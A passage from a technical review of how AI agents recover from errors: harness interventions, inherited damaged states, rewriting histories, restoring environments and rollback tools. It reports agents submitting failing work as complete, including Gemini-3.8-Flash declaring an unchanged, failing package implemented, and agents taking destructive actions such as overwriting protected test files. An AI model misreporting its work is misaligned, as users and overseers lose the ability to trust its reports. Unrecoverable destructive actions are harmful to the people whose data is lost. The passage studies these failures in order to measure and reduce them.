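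Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, showed the harm using a small language model trained to predict whether a run would fail. The predictor scored 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's history. The harness could intervene up to three times per run.

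On HotPotQA, a test of questions that require several pieces of information, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without interventions and between 35% and 39% with them, depending on the method. GLM-4.7 scored 70% without interventions and between 67% and 70% with them. Both models had the same predictor, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. The models seem to differ in how well they continue after an interruption.

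Whether an intervention pays depends on three quantities. Let $F$ be the share of runs that fail without it, $\rho$ the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and $\delta$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is then

$$\Delta = F\rho - (1-F)\,\delta$$

which is positive only if

$$F > \frac{\delta}{\rho + \delta}$$

In a trial of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time by itself. Interventions turned about 12% of those failures into successes, but also turned about 56% of the successes into failures. At these rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time by itself, as Qwen-3-8B did. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best method raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. At the trial's rates, an agent that succeeds half the time would lose about 22 percentage points.

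The same rule works for a single error if $F$ is the chance that the agent won't repair it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 34% of its errors unrepaired in ReInBench. At that rate, a harness that intervened at every error would break even only if it fixed the errors the agent would have left at about twice the rate at which it spoiled repairs that would have succeeded. A harness that could identify the errors the agent wouldn't repair could use a much cruder intervention and still do more good than harm.

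### Predicting repair when the error occurs

Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF for this purpose. Given the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, it predicts whether the agent will repair the error. ReCoF combines classifiers trained on the text and screenshots of earlier errors with a language model's judgment of the current case. The researchers tested it on 238 desktop errors from tasks that were not in its training data. The second column shows the accuracy of always predicting a repair, calculated from the paper's results.

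| Model that made the error | Always predict repair | Ask a language model | ReCoF | Unrepaired errors ReCoF caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 76% | 77% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 67% | 77% | 59% |

ReCoF was right about three quarters of the time, so the first few steps contain some evidence of whether a repair will follow. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, it did no better than asking a language model, after allowing for variation between training runs. When ReCoF predicted that an error would stay unrepaired, it was right about 70% of the time for all three models.

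The prediction is accurate enough to change the decision about whether to intervene. If 72% of the errors flagged for Claude Sonnet 4.5 will stay unrepaired, an intervention does more good than harm even if it spoils repairs at twice the rate at which it fixes errors the agent would have left unrepaired. Without the prediction, it would have to fix those errors at about twice the rate at which it spoiled repairs.

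The test was easier than real use because Duan and colleagues told ReCoF which step contained the error. A real harness would first have to find the error, and would sometimes interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong. The researchers also didn't carry out any interventions, so we don't know whether acting on the predictions would have helped agents complete more tasks.

Since many repairs come within two or three steps, a harness could wait that long after an error and intervene only if the error is still there. The GUI-RobustEval results suggest that waiting makes recovery harder, because agents did worse when they took over after five wrong steps than after one. Waiting does much more harm if the damage becomes permanent in the meantime. If the boat company's tool e-mails customers as soon as a date changes, the harness has to stop the command for booking 9 before the tool executes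 it.

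## Performance when the starting state is already damaged

Most agent benchmarks start every run in a clean environment and record whether the task succeeded. Success rates don't measure how well an agent repairs damage, because an agent can earn the same score by making few errors or by fixing many. For example, in the simple model with repair, one agent might make an error at 1% of steps and repair faulty work at 20%, while another makes errors at 0.5% and repairs them at 10%. If they start with clean work, both finish a 100-step task with clean work about 95% of the time. But if the work already contains an error at the start, the first agent has clean work after five steps 66% of the time, and the second 41%.

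Researchers can create a damaged starting state by letting one agent attempt a task and, if it fails, giving whatever it leaves behind to another agent with the original task and tests. The damage then comes from a real failure, but the agent being tested usually didn't cause it.

### Replaying failed terminal runs

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) applies this method to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak model, attempted the tasks first. Five other models then started from the environments its failed runs had produced. These five models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench.

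The damage probably explains only part of that drop. Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed, which are probably harder than average. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10% of Terminal-Bench, and the other models could solve all of those tasks too, their average on the remaining tasks would be about 18% even from a clean start.

The models' ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third on Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 came first, although it had scored only 20.2% from a clean start. *Recovery-Bench* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the benchmark, also reports GPT-5's improvement and treats recovery as a separate measure of performance. Harder tasks wouldn't readily explain why GPT-5 overtook Claude 4 Sonnet, though they could lower every score. The new ranking may not hold for other kinds of error, however, because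 the comparison covers only five models and one source of damage.

Letta tested three versions of the handover. The new agent received the damaged environment alone, the environment with a summary of the earlier actions, or the environment with the full history of those actions. Scores with the environment alone were well below those from a clean start. They were lower still with the summary, and lowest with the full history. Letta builds memory systems for agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that raw histories do harm, but other researchers have found similar effects.

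### When more history hurts

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, show that the effect depends on which model wrote the history. They interrupted a model partway through fixing a software bug and let a weaker or stronger model from the same family finish the job. The second model always received the edited files, along with the full history, a summary by the first model, or neither. The table shows the share of bugs fixed.

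| Model that finishes the job | Model that started it | Full history | Summary | No history | Finishing model alone, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

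The stronger models did better without the weaker model's history, but seeing the stronger model's history helped the weaker models. This fits Letta's result, since GPT-4o-mini's failed runs contained little that was useful to stronger models.

*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents and resumes the same task from the live environment. It found that a summary alone beat a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings. This is only weak evidence that the full history hurts, because if the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 of 18 about a quarter of the time. But the result does suggest that adding the full history doesn't reliably help.

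### Work that looks finished

In real use, an agent may not know that it has inherited a failure. A user might open a new session on code that an earlier agent declared finished and ask again for a feature that still doesn't work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation in *SWE-Residual*. They kept only failed work that the first agent had submitted as complete (a false success), and gave the next agent no history or warning.

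The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks in existing code repositories. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3, attempted them first, with up to eight hours per attempt. The researchers used a set of rules to remove attempts that passed, were never submitted, changed nothing or ended because of a technical fault. Two people reviewed the rest and removed attempts that weren't a coherent effort at the task and cases where the tests didn't match the request. The researchers then rebuilt each remaining state and confirmed that it was usable and still failed the hidden tests, which agents never see.

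This left 198 damaged states from 111 tasks, with 165 from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks. On DeepSWE, the earlier changes appear as uncommitted edits, so the new agent can run a standard Git command to see exactly what changed. On Terminal-Bench, the state can also include installed software and running programs.

Many of the states are close to correct. Slightly more than half of the DeepSWE states fail only one to three hidden tests. The median DeepSWE state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests, but this figure overstates the first agent's progress because some tests check features that worked before it started.

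Five other models then attempted each task from both the damaged state and a clean start, with the same request, tests and budget.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, damaged | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
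| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Unlike Letta's comparison, this one uses the same tasks in both conditions, so harder tasks can't explain the drop. The Terminal-Bench figures are less precise because each task accounts for almost five points.

The ranking on DeepSWE also changed when the starting state was damaged. Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from last to second, while Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from first to third.

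When started from the damaged state, Gemini-3.8-Flash also failed 75.4% of the DeepSWE tasks it had completed from a clean start. Some of those failures are due to chance, because each agent made only one clean attempt per task and might have failed a second. The averages in the table don't have this problem because they include every task.

### Acceptance bias

In every DeepSWE continuation, the agent inspected the changes it inherited, but in most of the failed ones it left the faults in place. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agent uses the inherited work to decide what remains to be done and doesn't check that work against the original request.

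In one DeepSWE task, Gemini-3.8-Flash started from an earlier agent's code, which failed 11 hidden tests. Gemini had passed all 11 when it started from a clean state. This time it inspected the changes, ran the package's tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing any files. Its closing message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changes a file that neither agent edited.

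| Agent | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing | Initially failing tests passed from a clean start | Initially failing tests passed from the damaged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 88.2% | 77.6% | 14.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.9% | 87.3% | 23.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 76.8% | 88.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.0% | 72.8% | 39.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 58.9% | 84.1% | 47.7% |

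The striking percentages in the first column partly reflect how close the starting states were to passing. If only one test fails at the start, any failed run that breaks nothing else must end with that same test failing, however hard the agent tried to fix it. The other two columns are stronger evidence because they show that the agents could pass most of these tests when they wrote the code themselves, but passed far fewer when they started from someone else's version.

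Agents that started from the damaged state also rarely edited files that the first agent had left alone. When the reference solution changed such files, agents edited at least one of them in 41% to 48% of clean runs but only 7% to 15% of runs from the damaged state. They often opened those files without changing them. This measure is less conclusive than the tests, because a correct repair may not need those files once the first agent has put the new code somewhere else.

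GPT-6-Sol identified the fault and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so identifying the fault did not always lead to a working repair.

Any agent could have discarded the inherited edits and started over with its full budget, but none did. Always starting over would have worked better for every model on these tasks, since it amounts to a clean start. The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because all 198 states were wrong and an agent in ordinary use wouldn't know that. Uncommitted edits also often belong to the user, who would be unhappy to lose them. Li and colleagues also cite FixedBench, where agents given bugs that had already been fixed often made unnecessary changes. A test that mixed correct and incorrect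 submissions would show whether agents trust finished work too much or can't tell which work to trust.

### Inherited errors and an agent's own

An agent that finds 21 June in the boat company's database faces the same wrong row whoever wrote it, but may be more or less likely to repair the row if the mistake was its own. The damage in SWE-Residual differs from self-caused damage in who made the errors, how the researchers selected them, and what the continuing agent remembers. These differences don't all shift the results in the same direction.

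Like injected errors, another model's errors may be easier for an agent to repair than its own, because they often occur in work the agent can do. From a clean start, the agents in SWE-Residual passed 73% to 88% of the initially failing tests. Agents would therefore look better at repair in SWE-Residual than they are with their own errors.

Two of the agents inherited some work from a model in their own family, which allows a rough test of whether agents do worse with errors made by a related model. The results show no consistent sign of this. Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate on states left by Qwen-3.8-27B was 63% of its clean-start rate on the same tasks, compared with 53% on states left by DeepSeek. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figure was 8% on GLM-5.3's states and 20% on DeepSeek's. But GLM-5.3's states were probably harder to repair, since Gemini-3.8-Flash, which belongs to neither family, showed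 a similar drop, from 31% on DeepSeek's states to 13% on GLM-5.3's. The groups cover different tasks, however, and two models from one family can still have different weaknesses.

Models also reject an error more readily when it appears to come from someone else, which again suggests that inherited errors are easier to correct. This effect may be weak for damage in files, because a file reaches the agent as tool output whoever wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* limits its conclusion to the role attached to a message, since its experiments don't separate that role from authorship. Gemini even claimed the inherited package as its own work in its closing message, so having no memory of writing it did not make the model suspicious.

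Selection probably makes the repair rate in these tests lower than in an ordinary run. The first agent could fix its errors before submitting, so most of the easy ones are already gone. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and agents repair 90% of them, while the other half are hidden and agents repair 10%. Out of 100 errors, the first agent would repair 50, and 45 of the remaining 50 would be hidden. A second agent with the same abilities would repair only 18% of those 50. In their study of natural repair, Duan and colleagues found that agents had repaired an average of 71.9% of errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Benchmarks built from failures draw only on the unsuccessful runs.

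The experiments by Ganz and colleagues also suggest that selection matters. In these experiments, stronger models took over a weaker model's unfinished work whether or not it contained a serious error. Without the weaker model's history, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 4 points compared with a clean start and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7, far less than any agent lost in SWE-Residual. The difference can't all be attributed to selection, because the tasks and models also differ and the new agent was told that another agent had worked on the files.

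Selection is less of a problem when a user reopens finished work and finds that it is wrong. The agent would then have to repair errors of its own that it had already missed or failed to repair, so those errors have passed the same kind of filter.

The missing history could make the results better or worse. An agent that remembers its run may know which part it never tested, or that it copied the date for booking 14 from booking 9. An agent with only the database has to work this out. But the history also contains the reasoning that led to the error, and earlier experiments found that models tend to stay close to a wrong draft. Letta's results and those of Ganz and colleagues support both possibilities, but in each case the history came from another model.

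### Agents returned to their own failures

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) comes closer to testing self-caused damage. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long tasks that often span several desktop applications. A pipeline found the decisive error in each run by comparing the run with the correct value at every step. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and human annotators verified both the error and the repairs. The harness then replayed the run to a point 0 to 25 steps after the error and let an agent continue, presenting the failed history as the agent's own, without a warning.

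At every takeover point, each of the six agents noticed at most 44.0% of the errors and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When Kimi-K3 continued from its own failures, it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors. Kimi-K3 was not simply a weak agent, since it had solved 66.9% of a related set of shorter tasks from a clean start.

Kimi-K3's low rate shows that an agent can also be poor at detecting errors in its own work. The rate isn't evidence that authorship caused the problem, because Kimi-K3 had already failed on these errors once. Many of the errors were also hard to see. Of those that Hu and colleagues annotated, 78.1% became visible three or more steps later, with a median delay of 17 steps, and the agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots.

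### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate authorship, researchers could take two models, A and B, of similar strength and have both attempt the same tasks. On tasks where both submitted failing work, each model would then continue from its own final state and from the other's, without any history. If $S_{ij}$ is the success rate of model $i$ on states left by model $j$, the effect of inheriting one's own errors is

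$$D = \frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2} - \frac{S_{AB}+S_{BA}}{2}$$

Each model and each set of states appears once on each side, so $D$ isn't biased when one model is better at repair or leaves harder errors. A negative $D$ would mean models repair their own errors less often than each other's.

The researchers would then repeat the runs with the history included, to see whether having a record of the mistake helps or hurts the agent. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) already uses a similar design for interrupted coding tasks, changing only the information handed over while keeping the files and both models fixed. A further version would show the agent the same history labelled either as its own or as another agent's, so any difference in the results would come from the label alone.

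To measure selection effects, the researchers would also save states at random points in the original runs, before anyone knew how those runs would end. Some of these states would contain errors that the agent was about to fix, and others would contain none. People or a program would have to identify the errors so that the researchers could compare how well models repair them, as well as how often they finish the task. Each model should also attempt every task several times from a clean start, to show how much its success varies without inherited damage.

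The methods needed for this experiment already exist. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) save an agent's failed environment together with its history, then have the model they are training continue from its own failures. Their prompt asks the model to recover, an instruction this experiment would leave out. Pakhomov and colleagues check that saved environments are faithful by running the same scripted actions in five restored copies and one uninterrupted environment, and requiring all six to end in the same state.

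## Restoring the environment, editing the history, or both

Suppose the boat company's agent has worked through all 40 bookings when an employee notices that booking 9 is on the wrong sailing. The error is now in the database and in the agent's history. Before the agent continues, the harness can change the database, the history, both or neither.

| What the harness does | What the database holds | What the history shows | Main risk |
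|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent continue | Five wrong dates | The wrong commands, each followed by "updated" | The agent misses some of the five |
| Restores the database to just before booking 9 | Old dates for bookings 9 to 40 | All 40 bookings "updated" | The agent treats 32 unmoved bookings as done |
| Rewrites the command for booking 9 to show 12 June | Five wrong dates | A correct command for booking 9 | The agent sees no reason to correct it |
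| Returns both to just before booking 9 | Old dates for bookings 9 to 40 | Only the first eight bookings | The agent makes the same slip again |

Continuing keeps the 35 correct bookings. Restoring the database removes even undetected errors, but it also discards correct work, as clearing the notebook did in LongDS-Bench. Editing the history might reduce self-conditioning, and many harnesses already shorten or tidy long histories for other reasons. Restoring both the database and the history keeps them consistent, but the agent has to redo 27 correct bookings.

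### Rewriting the history while the error remains

In November 2026, Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce published a study of what happens when a harness edits only the history. They stopped AgentCE-Bench runs about two thirds of the way through, at 319 points where the agent had put a wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, starting from an exact copy of the environment and one of four versions of the history. The errors arose naturally, but the models that took over had inherited them.

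| History given to the model that took over | Score |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note without any information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the wrong action and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had set the right value | 43.7% |

The score is the share of the next three unsolved squares that held the right value when the run ended. A square with a wrong value counts as unsolved. The paper calls this score recovery, although it also covers squares the first agent had never filled.

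Any extra message might change how a model behaves, so the truthful note should be compared with the empty one, which was also a user message and had the same length and position. Scores were 15 points higher with the truthful note than with the empty one (95% confidence interval 12 to 18). After the researchers padded the unedited and rewritten histories to the same length, rewriting lowered the score by 6 points (4 to 9). Both models did better with the note and worse with the rewriting. Both edits showed the model the right value, so simple copying can't explain the results.

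The most useful part of the note was the right value. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the wrong action but gave no replacement had no clear effect. A note with only the right value raised the score by 12 points, compared with 16 for the full note. This limits the method because a harness often doesn't know the right value, though at the boat company it could look up the date in the company's list. Of the original 15.2-point gain, 11.6 points came at the square the note named, so the note mainly helped the agent fix one error.

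The two edits differed in more than whether they were true, and those other differences may explain the results. The note appeared to come from the user and the false entry from the agent itself, and models respond more readily to corrections that seem to come from outside. The note also stated that the square still held a wrong value, while the rewritten history marked it as finished. A model that uses its history as a to-do list would return to the square after reading the note but skip it after reading the rewritten history. Neither account readily explains why rewriting did more harm at the other squares (4.1 of the 6.4 points) than at the square it concerned, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for this. Testing a false note and an honest correction within the agent's own entry would help separate these explanations, but the study included neither.

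Most runs (71%) used all 24 permitted steps, and runs with the rewritten history did so more often than runs with the truthful note. But the step limit can't have caused the gap between the two edits, because the gap was even larger after six steps.

The researchers also repeated the test on the same 319 states after repairing the wrong value in some copies of the environment. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, compared with making no changes. The last row is the sum of effects that the paper reports separately.

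| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| History rewritten | −6.0 | −5.1 |
| Environment repaired | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Both | −3.1 | +5.9 |

Rewriting the history did no clear harm to Claude Sonnet 5 once the environment matched it, as we would expect if the mismatch had caused the model's trouble. But GPT-5.5 lost about as much from rewriting when the new history was true (5.5 points) as when it was false (6.0). GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers analysed separately, lost 7.5 points with a true history and 11.6 with a false one. For GPT-5.5 at least, the mismatch explains little of the loss on this test, and the main cause is unknown.

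Another experiment tested whether a history edit matters only because it reveals an answer. The researchers repaired one of two squares and rewrote the history to show success at either that square or the other one. Agents did 4.6 points better on the remaining squares when the history matched the repair, although neither version gave them the values for those squares. This evidence is weak because the experiment ended early and nearly all of the effect came from one of the two squares.

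On AgentCE-Bench, 393 of the 1,074 supposedly finished runs contained an error like these, so a harness that cleans up histories would often encounter them. An unedited history still contains the wrong value, so a careful reader can compare it with the task. A summary reading "all squares filled" would remove that evidence, much as the rewriting did. However, the study changed only single entries and didn't test a system that summarizes whole histories.

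### When the history shows a change the database lacks

Restoring the database without editing the history creates a different mismatch, which Pakhomov and colleagues studied on AppWorld. They had GPT-5.5 start 65 tasks and stopped each run at its first successful change to application data, such as a new e-mail draft. They then either kept the change in the database or removed it and, separately, either kept the real success receipt or replaced it with an error message. The mismatches were therefore created deliberately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every task twice from each of the four combinations, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often agents completed the whole task.

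| | Success receipt | Failure receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

When the receipt matched the database, agents completed 45% or 49% of the tasks. Losing the change therefore made little difference if the history showed that it was missing, because the agent could make it again. With a false success receipt, completion fell to 28%. The boat company's agent would have the same problem if the harness restored the database but left 40 "updated" receipts in the history.

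After a success receipt, agents sent the same request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was present. Their histories were identical at the start, so the difference must come from what they then saw in the applications.

When the original change had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

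The researchers later tested six more models, for a total of eight. The value of a success receipt depended on the database in seven of them at the 95% confidence level, and in six at the stricter level the study had set. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect.

Part of the effect may come from the wording of the receipts. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipts were ordinary confirmations, sometimes with an identifier that the agent could use later. The planned analysis program also never ran, because of a problem with how the researchers had collected the data. They used a rewritten version, and a second, independent program produced the same results.

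### Returning both to one saved point

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that saves the history and the environment together, so that the two match after a rollback. It works in four steps:

1. Before each call to the model, the system saves the messages the model will receive and a snapshot of the files in its working directory. Together they form an aligned checkpoint.
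2. If the agent decides it is stuck, it requests a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note to itself about what failed and what to try instead.
4. The system restores the files, deletes the later messages from the history, adds the note, and lets the model continue.

If the agent is at step $T$ and returns to checkpoint $k$, the history and environment state change as follows:

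$$(h_T, s_T) \;\longrightarrow\; (h_k + m,\; s_k)$$

Here $m$ stands for the notes from this rewind and any earlier ones. The system takes everything before the checkpoint from its log, so it doesn't rerun any earlier commands. After the slip at booking 9, a useful note would be "Booking 9 belongs on 12 June, not 21 June."

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in a fixed order. The agent learns only the first one it failed and can then keep working. A run ends when every check passes, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same check.

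In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and rescue colleagues' work from deleted branches. Removing the passwords ends with a clean-up that permanently deletes anything not on a branch, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the colleagues' work.

The table compares three responses to a rejected submission. The errors were the agent's own, and the figures are averages over three runs.

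| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Allow the agent to rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage of rewinding over starting again could be due to chance. Zhuang and colleagues also tried letting the agent continue while a second model blocked actions it classified as unsafe, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 34.1%.

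A checkpoint can let an agent undo damage without losing earlier work. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomy files and build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid files. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and 26 attempts all failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, and finished the task.

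The advantage was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.4 completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks with rewinding, 78.7% when it continued, and 70.8% when it started over. Rewinding gained about four tasks over continuing. Rollback can help more on MettleBench because many of its tasks involve operations that the agent's ordinary tools can't undo, although every task can also be solved without it. Neither test limited steps or time, so the success rates don't reflect the extra steps and time spent repeating work.

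Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and resumed each one twice from the same state, once with rewinding and once without. Both times, the agent received a message about the repeated failure and a request to try something different. It rescued 30% of the runs with rewinding and 8% without. The choice of runs favoured rewinding, because continuing had already failed five times in a row in each one.

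### Restoring only one of the two

To find out which parts of AgentRewind matter, the researchers removed them one at a time with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench.

| What a rewind restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and history, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Files and history, without a note | 51.2% |
| History only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Nothing (the agent continued) | 62.2% |

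Restoring only the history did worse than never rewinding. The files still contained the agent's later changes, but its history no longer included the steps that made them. This agrees with the AgentCE-Bench result, although here the history was missing whole steps instead of containing a false one. Restoring only the files did barely better than never rewinding.

Restoring both the environment and the history without a note also did worse than continuing, likely because the researchers had set the model to always choose its most probable output. Given the same history and files, it would tend to repeat the same action. The loss might be smaller for a model that varies its choices, so this comparison may exaggerate how much the note helps.

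In all these tests, a program checked the agent's submission and reported that it was wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on such outside checks to show that an agent is stuck. Without one, an agent that has received 40 success messages has no reason to rewind.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

A harness can save too little of the environment, or save it at the wrong time. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) compares the common methods. A Git repository stores committed files, but not untracked files, installed packages or running programs. A snapshot of the file system includes the files and packages but not the running programs, while a snapshot of the programs leaves out the files. If the harness takes a snapshot while a command is running, the snapshot may combine files from before a change with programs from after it.

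Belayer saves files, running programs and the matching history together, after one action has finished and while the model is writing the next. It is meant to rescue training runs from crashes, not to correct an agent's mistakes, but both uses need a consistent saved point. AgentRewind covers less, restoring files in the working directory but not programs running outside it or changes made through an online service.

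Restoring even a perfect snapshot can cause damage if other people have changed the data since it was taken. Suppose a customer phones the boat company while the agent is working, and an employee moves booking 17 for them. Restoring the whole database to just before booking 9 would also erase the employee's change.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to undo an agent's edits to small text files that someone else had since edited. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A method that merges changes removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

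In a similar database test, the researchers reversed a change only if the row still held the value the agent had written. For booking 9, that means setting the date back to 12 June only if it is still 21 June. This protects an employee's later correction, but the harness must know which rows the agent changed. The tests show that these problems can occur but not how often, since the researchers designed each case.

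### Messages, payments and compensating actions

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore something exactly only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it. A sent e-mail fails the last condition even if the agent can delete its own copy.

When an agent can't restore the original state exactly, it may be able to take a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the effect of an old one. This differs from compensation in fault-tolerant computing, which repairs the damaged state itself. If the boat company has charged a customer a rebooking fee by mistake, a refund returns the money, but both payments stay on the customer's statement. If the agent has e-mailed the wrong date, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have bought a train ticket for 21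 June.

Returning the history and the database to an earlier point makes such cases harder in one way, because it deletes the agent's only record of the e-mail. The same kind of mismatch, where the history lacks something that has already happened, led Claude Sonnet 5 to add duplicate rows on AppWorld. Here, the agent might e-mail the customer again without mentioning that the first message was wrong. A note carried back to the checkpoint should therefore list every message sent and payment made since the checkpoint.

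Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 agent tools from 20 software packages. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 18 compensable. These labels are uncertain. In a review, one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with help from an AI system and agreed with only 75 of the labels, usually choosing a more severe class for the others. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each tool.

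Other steps may already depend on the result an agent wants to undo. In *DART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a scheduling assistant that finds possible meeting times and then sends invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be out of date, the assistant can repeat the search, but the invitations it sent may name a time that no longer works. DART therefore does not roll back a step if later completed work has used its output. At the boat company, it would not roll back booking 9 alone, because bookings 14, 22 and 31 copied its date.

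When DART refuses, it reruns the whole task, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe but wasteful. "Always safe" seems too strong for their own example, because a rerun doesn't withdraw the first invitations, and participants will have two unless the assistant cancels the first ones. DART also needs people to define in advance where each step ends and which effects it may reverse, and it handles only failures that have already been detected.

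Few researchers have worked on restoring an agent's environment or editing its history. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory or state, and some of these systems can only reverse changes to their own memory. Even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

### Public reports from 50 systems

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how recovery works in practice in 26 coding agents, 12 systems for running agents over long periods, and 12 research systems. The review considers eight mechanisms, including checkpoints, rollback, retries, human approval and logs. For the 38 non-research systems, Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of someone using one of these mechanisms in a real run.

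| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Full recovery | 19 |
| Partial recovery | 54 |
| Failure | 45 |
| Unclear | 10 |

Mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the worst record. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. The colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests were lost in a similar way. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's changes but left those of its sub-agents in place.

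These numbers don't measure how often recovery fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is a GitHub issue, and people usually open an issue when something has gone wrong. Suppose a rollback command works fully 950 times in 1,000. If users report 14 of the 50 failures and one of the successes, one in 15 public reports will describe a full recovery, the same share the review found. The reports could also understate the failure rate, since users who don't notice that a rollback was incomplete won't report it.

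The review also includes at most one report per combination of system and mechanism, so a popular agent with thousands of successful rollbacks counts no more than an obscure one with a single failure. Comparisons between mechanisms have similar problems. Logs led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, but people mostly mention a log when it helped them find the problem.

Two language models graded the evidence separately and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Language models also settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade, but no second person checked them independently.

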